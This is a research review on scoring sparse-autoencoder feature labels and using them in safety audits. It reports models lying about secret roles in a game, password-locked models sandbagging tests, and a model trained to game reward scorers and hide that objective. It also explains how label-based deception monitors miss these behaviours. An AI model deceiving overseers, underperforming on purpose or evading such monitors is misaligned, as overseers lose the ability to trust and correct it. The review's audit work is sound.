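The way a test is built can also affect its scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined the fuzzing texts stored on Neuronpedia. Each active text is a window of 17 tokens centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is always marked. In the inactive texts, that token is almost never marked. A rule that checks only whether the central token is marked beat the stored results of language-model scorers without using the label. A high score on these texts is therefore not evidence of a good label, although this result doesn't prove that the scorers relied on the same cue. In texts without the cue, shuffled labels scored close to zero, as they should.

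### What McCann proved about collisions

Every score described so far tests one label against one feature. McCann argues that such scores therefore cannot detect label collisions, and offers a proof. Suppose features *f* and *g* have the same label and are active on exactly the same texts in the test set. A detection score depends only on a feature's label and on which texts the feature is active on, so *f* and *g* must get the same score.

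The proof is correct, and McCann calls it trivial in form, but it relies on the very strong assumption that both features are active on exactly the same texts. No description of those texts could distinguish the two features, so the collision is not a flaw in the label. Collisions between features that are active on different texts are more worrying, and the proof does not cover them.

A label shared by two features must cause errors if the features are active on different texts. Given the same label and text, the scorer makes the same prediction for both features, so when only one is active, the prediction is wrong for one of them. If this happens on *D* texts, the scorer makes at least *D* errors across the two features, however good it is. If one label scores perfectly on both features over all the data, the features are therefore active on exactly the same texts.

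Suppose that, among the six images, one neuron is active on the two dogs and another on the cat, and both are labeled "pet". The label wrongly implies that the first neuron is active on the cat and that the second is active on both dogs. Sharing the label therefore causes three errors, one for each image on which the neurons differ. The label's IoU is 2/3 for the dog neuron and 1/3 for the cat neuron, an average of 0.5.

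No other label that the two neurons share could have a higher average. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance: going from one set to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If *J* is the overlap between the active cases of two features, this gives

(1 − IoU of the label with *f*) + (1 − IoU of the label with *g*) ≥ 1 − *J*,

so the average IoU can't exceed (1 + *J*)/2. For two features with an overlap of 0.2, the limit is 0.6. For features that are never active together, *J* is 0 and the limit is 0.5. If *n* features are never active together, the average for their shared label is at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 for a hundred features.

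A score based on all the data could therefore reveal this kind of collision, but researchers rarely use all the data. Suppose our million texts also include 500 about dogs, and that a dog feature and a cat feature share the label "pets". The IoU is 0.5 for the dog feature and 0.2 for the cat feature. With 100 random inactive texts per feature, both will usually get nearly perfect detection scores, because texts about other pets seldom appear in the sample.

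Other differences remain hidden from detection however large the sample is:

- *Position.* One of Anthropic's base64 features is active on letters and another on digits, but most base64 strings contain both. Over whole texts, the features look almost identical. Fuzzing could separate them because it tests single tokens.
- *Strength.* Two features may be active on the same tokens, one strongly on "managers" and the other strongly on "cars". Detection treats any activation as a yes, whereas simulation predicts the strength.
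- *Layer.* A feature and its copy in a later layer may be active on the same texts. No description of those texts can say which layer a feature belongs to, but its identifier can.
- *Effect.* Features that are active on the same texts can promote different words. An intervention score tests effects, although McCann points out that one label may correctly predict the effects of several related features.

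McCann acknowledges that the assumption is strong and says the approximate version matters more: experts would probably give two features the same label only if both were active on similar texts, so their scores should be similar. The experts' notes suggest that this similarity has limits. They noted that one "plural nouns" feature was active in "algebra contexts", another in "scientific and coding contexts" and another in "multiple languages". The first two may seldom be active together. Of the 722 features, 70 have notes, and 39 of those notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which are missing from any list that shows only the labels.

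McCann also expects selection by detection score to favour generic labels. This is plausible when the inactive texts are random, because a broader label matches a few more active texts and wrongly matches very few inactive ones. If the inactive texts were hard cases, the broader label would wrongly match enough of them to lower its score overall.

### Scoring a label against its neighbours

McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, tests a label on texts that separate its feature from similar ones:

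1. Run a large sample of texts through the model and record which features are active on each.
2. For feature *f*, find the *k* other features whose active texts overlap most with its own.
3. For each of these neighbours *g*, draw *m* pairs of texts. In each pair, only *f* is active on one text and only *g* on the other.
4. Give the scorer the label of *f* and have it estimate, for each text separately, the probability that *f* is active.
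5. Count a success when the text that activates *f* gets the higher probability. The score is the share of successes, averaged over the neighbours.

Suppose *f* is the dog feature, *g* is the cat feature and *m* is 4. The scorer might give these probabilities:

| Pair | "pets": dog text, cat text | "dogs": dog text, cat text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.10 |
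| 3 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.08 |

With the label "pets", the dog text wins two of four pairs, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. With "dogs", it wins all four, for a score of 1. The two labels would score about equally on detection with random inactive texts.

When the scorer gives both texts the same probability, McCann's formula counts the tie as a failure. A scorer that gave 0.9 to every text about pets would therefore produce a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would correct this small flaw.

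The choice of neighbours is a bigger problem. Few texts are about both dogs and cats, so the two features' active texts might barely overlap. Features for leashes, vets or walks could all rank ahead of the cat feature, and then the test would never compare the two features that share a label. McCann suggests that one could also pick neighbours by similar decoder directions or embeddings, and expects the choice to make little difference to how labels rank, but hasn't tested this. Including features with the same or very similar labels would make sure the test covers known collisions.

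Averaging can also hide a collision. If a label separates its feature perfectly from seven neighbours but not at all from the eighth, it still scores (7 × 1 + 0.5)/8 = 0.94. The score for the worst neighbour would be more informative, but it would need more than the four pairs per neighbour that McCann suggests, because a scorer who guesses gets all four right 6% of the time. The overall average is also imprecise. If the 32 pairs are independent, a label no better than guessing will usually score between 0.33 and 0.67.

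If two features are active on exactly the same texts, there are no texts to draw in step 3, so the discrimination score is undefined. This is the case that McCann's proof covers. The score is also undefined if *f* is active on dogs and *g* on all pets, because no text activates *f* alone. A researcher would then need to compare the features' effects, or use texts that activate only *g* to check whether the label of *f* is too broad.

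McCann estimates that this test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That seems too high, because 32 pairs require 64 judgments, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature in their comparison of labelling methods. Their scorer avoids repeating some instructions by reading five texts at once, but the two methods should still need computation of the same order of magnitude. Finding the neighbours takes extra computation, since an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, but this step doesn't need a language model.

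### Dividing by the number of features that share a label

McCann also proposes a cheaper correction, which needs no new judgments:

adjusted score = detection score / number of features with the same label.

A "plural nouns" feature with a detection score of 0.95 would have an adjusted score of 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

This rule is easy to defeat. If someone renames the features "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on, every label is unique and the adjusted score returns to 0.95, although readers learn nothing about how the features differ. Synonyms have the same effect. Adding numbers to the labels would not change the discrimination score, because they do not help the scorer choose between two texts.

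The rule can also reward bad labels. Suppose two features share an accurate label with a detection score of 0.9, so that each has an adjusted score of 0.45. A useless label that no other feature has would rank higher, because guessing gives a detection score of about 0.5. The penalty is the same when the two features are copies of each other in neighbouring layers, where sharing a label does no harm. A label's adjusted score can also fall without any change to the label or its feature, because the number of features per label tends to grow as people label more of the dictionary. The number of features that share a label is worth reporting as a separate figure.

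### What researchers have run so far

Nobody appears to have run either of McCann's scores on a large set of labels. McCann's paper gives the procedure for the discrimination score but no results, and uses the adjusted score only to point out that "plural nouns" would lose a factor of 101. The closest tests are small, like the one with neighbouring features in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, or measure something else. The distant-pair collision rate in *SAEExplainer* covers 2,000 features but doesn't measure whether a reader can match a label to a text. The paper's annotators did have to choose between similar texts, but for only 50 features.

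An older test at Anthropic resembled discrimination scoring but didn't use labels. Lindsey and colleagues had noticed that SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but are active in different contexts. In their sort test, Claude reads the strongest examples for two features, then decides which feature a further text is more likely to activate. However, the published comparison of SAEs used random pairs of features, most of which are about unrelated subjects, so it provides little evidence about the similar features that prompted the test.

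*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also tests features without using their labels. A judge sees four texts that activate a feature and one "intruder" that activates some other feature, and has to find the intruder. Human judges, who were the researchers themselves, succeeded 64% of the time on 105 features, where guessing would give 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Here too, the intruders came from other features in general. Drawing them from features with the same label would test whether features that share a label differ visibly.

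Running each test twice, once with labels and once with example texts, would help show whether the labels omit a difference that the examples contain. If a scorer can sort new texts between two "plural nouns" features using their examples but not their labels, the examples show a difference that the labels omit. If it fails with the examples too, rewriting the labels from the same examples is unlikely to help. For the 593 features that share labels in the experts' set, comparing each with up to eight others of the same label would take at most about 38,000 judgments per test, far fewer than the attempt to rebuild one layer of Pythia required.

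## Safety audits that look for features by label

Safety auditors check whether a model behaves in ways that its developers want to prevent, such as lying to the people who oversee it. An auditor who has an SAE for the model can search its feature labels for "deception", then check whether the matching features are active while the model answers questions. Even if none is active, the model may still be lying.

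In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and argue that governance frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without one. Looking inside the model could help in principle, but Seth and Sankarapu consider the methods too immature to provide the evidence on their own. One failure they cite is the use of automatically labelled SAE features to detect deception.

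### From "no active feature" to "no deception"

The auditor's conclusion depends on four premises.

| Premise | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| Whenever the model deceives, some feature in the SAE is active because of it | The model may have no single internal state for deception, or the SAE may have missed it |
| The auditor's search finds that feature's label | The feature may have some other label, while "deception" describes features for texts that mention deception |
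| The auditor checks that feature | Many features may have matching labels, and the auditor may inspect only a few |
| The feature would be active in the transcripts that the auditor examines | The model may deceive only in other situations |

It is a strong assumption that a model has a feature that must be active whenever it deceives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as the easiest possible case for a detector and compares it to interrogation, which works to the extent that people feel stress when they lie. Liars commonly feel stress, but a person can lie without it.

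Even if the feature an auditor is looking for exists, an over-broad label can lead the auditor to a different one. An explainer might label a feature "deception" because it is active on crime novels, news about fraud and advice on spotting scams. A lie need not resemble any of these texts. For example, "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, and whether it is a lie depends on who writes it. The feature could therefore be inactive during every lie the model tells and active during an honest answer about con artists, so an auditor could learn little from it about whether the model is lying.

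A label collision mainly threatens the premise that the auditor checks the right feature. Suppose an SAE has 101 features labelled "deception", as many as the "plural nouns" features in the experts' set, and only one of them is active when the model lies. An auditor who inspects five at random has a 5/101 chance of including that one, or about 5%. Suppose also that the auditor began with a 20% suspicion that the model was lying in a particular transcript. After finding five inactive features, the auditor should revise this to

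(0.2 × 96/101) / (0.2 × 96/101 + 0.8) ≈ 19.2%.

The five inspections have hardly changed anything. But if ten of the 101 features were active during lies, inspecting five would have a 41% chance of revealing at least one of them. The damage therefore depends on how many of the features with the same label have the same function.

A program can check all 101 features at once, but this can produce many false alarms. If each feature is active on 1% of honest transcripts, independently of the others, at least one will be active on 64% of them. The auditor then has to work out which alarms matter, and can't do so from identical labels. Checking every match also misses any relevant feature with an unexpected label. If there is only an even chance that the relevant feature is among the 101, finding them all inactive should lower the 20% suspicion to 11%, which is useful but still leaves considerable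 doubt.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried this kind of label search on models they could catch lying. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to two hidden factions. The model received a made-up transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. Its secret role was Fascist Leader, and its side would win immediately if the other players elected it president. Two players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules prohibited lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them.

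All 38 models that the team tested lied about their faction at least once. They also lied in versions with less political names, such as Snails and Slugs. A model could meet this criterion without lying often. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials, and a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. The number of trials also varied, from 2 to 30 per model. The prompt began with the instruction "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", so the results do not show that the models would lie unprompted. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, but neither matters much for testing the labels, because that requires only some clear lies.

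For that test, the team used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched its labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", as an auditor might. Four of the features they found were inactive in most of the lies:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

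Only feature 5665, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. An auditor who searched for "deception" alone would probably have missed it.

The most striking failure is feature 1741, which was mostly inactive when a candidate lied about party membership in an election speech. That lie is a textbook case of a falsehood in political speech, so the feature's label is too broad. The labels of features 14971 and 6442 raise the other problem. One mentions betrayal and the other manipulation, but a reader can't tell from this which feature, if either, should respond to a lie in a game.

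DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation values or rates for these features, and an appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged". That phrase may refer to the keyword search, but if it refers to activity, it contradicts the main result. The prompt also repeatedly mentions lying and includes a reminder that the system can't detect lies. A feature for texts that mention deception should be active on that part of the prompt, even if it isn't active on the lie itself. Reporting the activations token by token would show whether these features respond to the topic of deception, the act of deceiving, or neither.

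The team also ran the features on texts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid its use of inside information from its managers. The features were inactive on the examples the team selected. But GPT-4 wrote those lies and Gemma only read them, so there is no reason to expect a feature that tracks Gemma's own dishonesty to be active.

The "deception" features may also have stayed inactive during the game because a model told to play a hidden role can represent the task as acting or strategy, much as a poker player doesn't regard a bluff as fraud. In that case, the features might still activate in a model that was trying to mislead its developers. DeLeeuw and colleagues' results can't rule out this explanation, but an auditor who relies on the labels would need evidence for it.

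### Turning "deception" down

Steering can test whether features with these labels influence lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They picked more than 100 features by hand, many with labels about deception, lying, scheming or concealment, and adjusted them between −1 (full suppression) and +1 (maximum activation) in the Snails and Slugs version of the game. Fully suppressing any single feature did not stop the lying. The model lied whether they set the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could control at least some topics.

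The team lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented a lie, but made the text much less coherent. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. An auditor looking for features connected with honesty would have no reason to examine this last feature, because its label describes grammar.

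Suppressing one feature at a time is a weak test if the SAE has split a concept among several features, because the others may sustain the behaviour. Goodfire's dictionary has many features that could each represent part of deception. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered the same model with features labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions", along with others about roleplay. The first label matches the one that DeLeeuw and colleagues singled out. Someone trying to detect or prevent a particular lie could not tell from the labels which of the three features to use.

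Berg and colleagues steered with two to four features at once and tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model's average truthfulness score was 0.44 when they suppressed the features and 0.20 when they amplified them, and suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. So features with "deception" in their labels can influence whether a model's answers are true.

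This doesn't contradict the failure in the game, because repeating a misconception is different from lying about a secret role, and TruthfulQA doesn't reward the model for a false answer. The comparison between suppression and amplification also doesn't show whether suppression made the answers more truthful than usual or amplification made them less truthful, perhaps by pushing the model towards stories about trickery. A direct test would use the same combinations of features in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, with random combinations as a control.

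Berg and colleagues also drew a conclusion that relies heavily on the labels. When prompted to focus on its own focusing, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified. They suggest that, if this result is taken at face value, the model may be playing a role when it denies being conscious. This follows only if the features represent the model's own insincerity. If they represent stories about deceit, or the habits of a particular character, suppressing them could change the answer without making it more sincere. The TruthfulQA result gives Berg and colleagues' reading some support because it measures accuracy and doesn't rely on a label, but it concerns facts about the world that anyone can check, unlike the model's claims about being conscious.

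### Finding features without searching for a word

In the second half of their study, DeLeeuw and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from responses that differed and looking for features that differed with them. They wrote 149 prompts that gave a model the chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three classes. "Engagement" meant that the model made the trade, "helpful" meant that it found the trade but did not carry it out, and "refusal" covered everything else, which was most of the responses.

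They then ranked features by

|average activation in engagement responses − average activation in refusals|,

which requires no labels. They also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which similar items sit close together. Engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters, both with an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and with one for the 70-billion-parameter model. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that activations as a whole can distinguish the two kinds of behaviour even when labelled features fail.

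But the clusters may reflect what the responses are about. A response that makes a trade has to specify what to buy and how much, while a refusal doesn't. The labels of the most discriminating features in the smaller model fit this explanation well: "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A simple program that looked for an order form in the text might separate the responses about as well.

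The two halves of the study also test different behaviours. The model makes a false statement in the game, but in the trading task it decides whether to break a rule, which it can do without deceiving anyone. The gap between the labelled features, which failed, and the unlabelled activations, which succeeded, therefore partly reflects the trading task being easier. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same lies and test them on new prompts, because with about 65,000 features and 149 responses, some features will differ between the classes by chance.

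*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison, though it doesn't test labels. It trained classifiers to detect several types of lie in Gemma 2 27B, using either raw activations or SAE features from the same layer. The SAE features gave no clear improvement overall, but they preserved the information about deception in the raw activations. An SAE can therefore carry useful evidence of lying across many features even when no feature with "deception" in its label is active, and an auditor who checks only features with that label will miss it.

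### Suspicious labels in a sandbagging audit

Labels can also lead an auditor to something worth investigating. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in tests. A red team trained five models, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B that did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them.

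The blue team did not use SAEs. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers ran Cedar, Oak and the original Llama through Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, which has 65,536 features. They recorded the ten most active features in each of 100 responses to ordinary instructions. The table shows how many responses had each feature in the top ten.

| Feature and subject of its label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
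|---|---|---|---|
| 54533, explaining a programming error and its solution | 6 or fewer | 100 | 9 |
| 4028, careful language with hedging | 6 or fewer | 68 | 99 |
| 49939, rejecting the user's request | 6 or fewer | 11 or fewer | 60 |
| 33404, Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | 6 or fewer | 81 | 35 |

Taylor and colleagues regard the features about errors, hedging and refusal as potentially suspicious. These features could be weak evidence that a model knowingly makes mistakes or withholds its best work. The features most active in the original model were mostly about tasks, such as step-by-step reasoning. An auditor who read only the labels for Cedar and Oak might well have decided, rightly, to look more closely.

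It is less clear that the labels pointed to the right reason. The features were already prominent under the ordinary instructions, which were a harmless control, so they may reflect a general effect of the extra training. Feature 33404, whose label is about grammatical particles in Indonesian or Malay, shows much the same pattern as the others in Cedar. Unless the red team had given the model some habit involving those languages, the label describes the feature poorly there. Taylor and colleagues did not count the feature as suspicious, presumably because nothing about grammatical particles suggests sandbagging. But if this label doesn't describe what its feature does in Cedar, the label about programming errors may not either.

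In the original Llama, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the game's tests was 57634, labeled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request". The model never explicitly refused in these tests. Taylor and colleagues note that a blue team that saw this feature in a model under audit might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

Grouping the features by subject would make this confusion worse. Features 57634 and 49939 both concern refusal, so a summary could easily call each a "refusal feature". On the tests, feature 57634 was among the ten most active features overall in both the original model and Oak, while feature 49939 was in the top ten only for Oak. A shared label would hide this difference, because "refusal" would appear in the top ten for both the honest model and the sandbagger. This is the closest the audit comes to a label collision,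 though it is unknown whether feature 49939 had anything to do with sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues also examined feature 17006, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", which sounds like a good sign of deliberate errors. In Cedar, its activity rose more between the ordinary instructions and the tests than it did in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the feature's lower-than-normal activity on the ordinary instructions. Its activity also corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar was sandbagging. In Oak, there was no significant difference with and without the password, so the feature could not have been used to tell when Oak was holding back.

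The password is a valuable check because it changes the behaviour without changing the model, but a real auditor would not have it. The blue team did not have the original Llama for comparison either. Without these, the labels would have been harder to interpret, and a suspicious label is easier to recognise when you already know which models misbehave. Taylor and colleagues say they remain "largely divided" over how useful SAEs would have been during the game.

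For stronger evidence, they suggest suppressing or steering with the suspicious features and measuring whether test performance changes. If suppressing feature 49939 improved Oak's performance on the task it was sandbagging, that would link the feature to the behaviour whatever its label. The same intervention would also have to leave an honest model's score roughly unchanged. This control matters because two other methods in the study sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights raised performance in both locked and unlocked models, and training on a single correct example fully restored the sandbaggers' abilities but also helped some benign models.

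### Concealing an objective and confessing it

Goodfire's labels can also be compared with features that separate two kinds of response. An independent researcher studied another altered version of Llama 3.3 70B, trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI responses and to hide that it was doing so. A public dataset contains 3,573 prompts about this behavior, each with one response that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher ran the responses through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over each response, and used an SAE to find features that were more active on the responses that concealed the objective.

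Testing 65,536 features will produce many differences by chance, so the researcher used a strict p-value threshold of 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. By the researcher's count, 43 features passed. The SAE was for the same layer and had the same number of features as the one Taylor and colleagues used, so the feature numbers very probably refer to the same dictionary. Four of the published features appear in both studies, so Goodfire's labels can be put next to the results. Each figure is how much more active the feature was, on average, on concealing responses than on confessing ones.

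| Feature and subject of its label | Difference in the altered model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 53054, keeping a careful, diplomatic tone | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634, explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |
| 33404, Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 4028, careful language with hedging | 0.0144 | not given |

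A search for "deception" or "concealment" would find none of these four. The label for 53054 is still informative, since the researcher noticed that this feature is often active on responses that praise the question and then avoid it. But tact is also common in honest answers, so the label covers far more than evasion. Feature 57634, the refusal feature that was prominent in the original Llama, falls short of the strict threshold. The researcher lists 4028 among the 43, but its published probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ is about six times too high to meet that threshold.

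These differences call for caution because they also appeared in the original Llama, which had no hidden objective. On the same texts, the original model showed half the altered model's difference for feature 53054 and a larger difference for feature 57634. These features seem to respond at least partly to how an evasive answer is written. The responses given to the altered model also came from the dataset, so it was processing examples of concealment rather than deciding to conceal anything. When the researcher included the rest of the conversation, the effect disappeared.

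Training could also explain part of the result. The dataset marks the concealing responses as preferred, and the model learned to favour them. A feature such as 33404, which showed no difference in the original model, might therefore mark text that resembles what the model learned to write. One control counts against a general version of this explanation, because the features did not separate pairs of responses about exploiting the scoring flaws, which came from a different training dataset. Steering with the 43 features while the model writes its own answers would better test whether any of them contributes to concealment.

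### Whether collisions caused the errors

These cases show that labels can both mislead and help auditors, but none of the studies isolates label collision as the cause of an error. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, the search could have failed because Gemma has no general deception feature, the relevant feature has an unexpected label, the labels are too broad, or the model treats the game as roleplay. Several features had similar labels, but that doesn't show that confusion between them caused the failure. The team checked all the features they named, so the problem was not having too many to inspect.

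In the steering experiments, the difficulty may be that several features contribute to the same function, which perfect labels would not change. In the sandbagging audit, an auditor could confuse two refusal features, but none relied on them during the game. The concealment study chose features by their activity and did not test how anyone would use their labels.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the labels by giving two groups of auditors the same models, transcripts and features. One group would see the ordinary labels, and the other would see labels that contrast each feature with its neighbours. The organisers would have to know in advance which features affect the hidden behaviour. If the second group found those features more often, the difference would be due to the labels. A third group, with longer labels that did not contrast the features, would show whether extra detail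 alone was enough.

### How auditors choose features now

Some recent work avoids the problem by choosing features for what they do. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) started with prompts in which a model could reveal or withhold a secret key. For a feature with activation *x*, it changed the activation to

*x* + 5*x* if the model had revealed the key, or *x* − 5*x* if it had withheld it.

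If the response flipped, the feature went on a list of deception features, which eventually had 112 entries. A feature with a label about grammar could get onto this list, and one labelled "deception" would stay off it if it had no effect.

The list's name is still a label, and it may be too broad. The experiment counted every response that withheld the key as deceptive, even if the model openly declined to share it. Some of the 112 features may therefore control secrecy or refusal. Strong steering can also change an answer by disrupting the text, as with the coffee features. Repeating the test on prompts where keeping a secret and lying lead to different answers would help separate these possibilities.

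Labels are still useful alongside other evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, worked with a model's own neurons, which need no SAE. An AI agent or a similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and a readout of what they contribute to the model's output. The passages or the readout could then reveal that a neuron's description was misleading. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing an altered model's neurons with those of the original version also helped an auditor find behaviours trained into the altered model.

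Seth and Sankarapu likewise recommend evidence that doesn't depend on a feature's name. They propose giving outside auditors enough access to train classifiers on a model's activations, replace activations and observe the effect, and compare a model before and after training. Training the classifiers requires examples of the behaviour in question, and the comparison requires the earlier model, which the blue team in the sandbagging game did not have. Developers would have to agree to share the examples and the earlier model.

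Anthropic has moved towards tools that describe activations in text, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss a problem. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. As of December 2026, however, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
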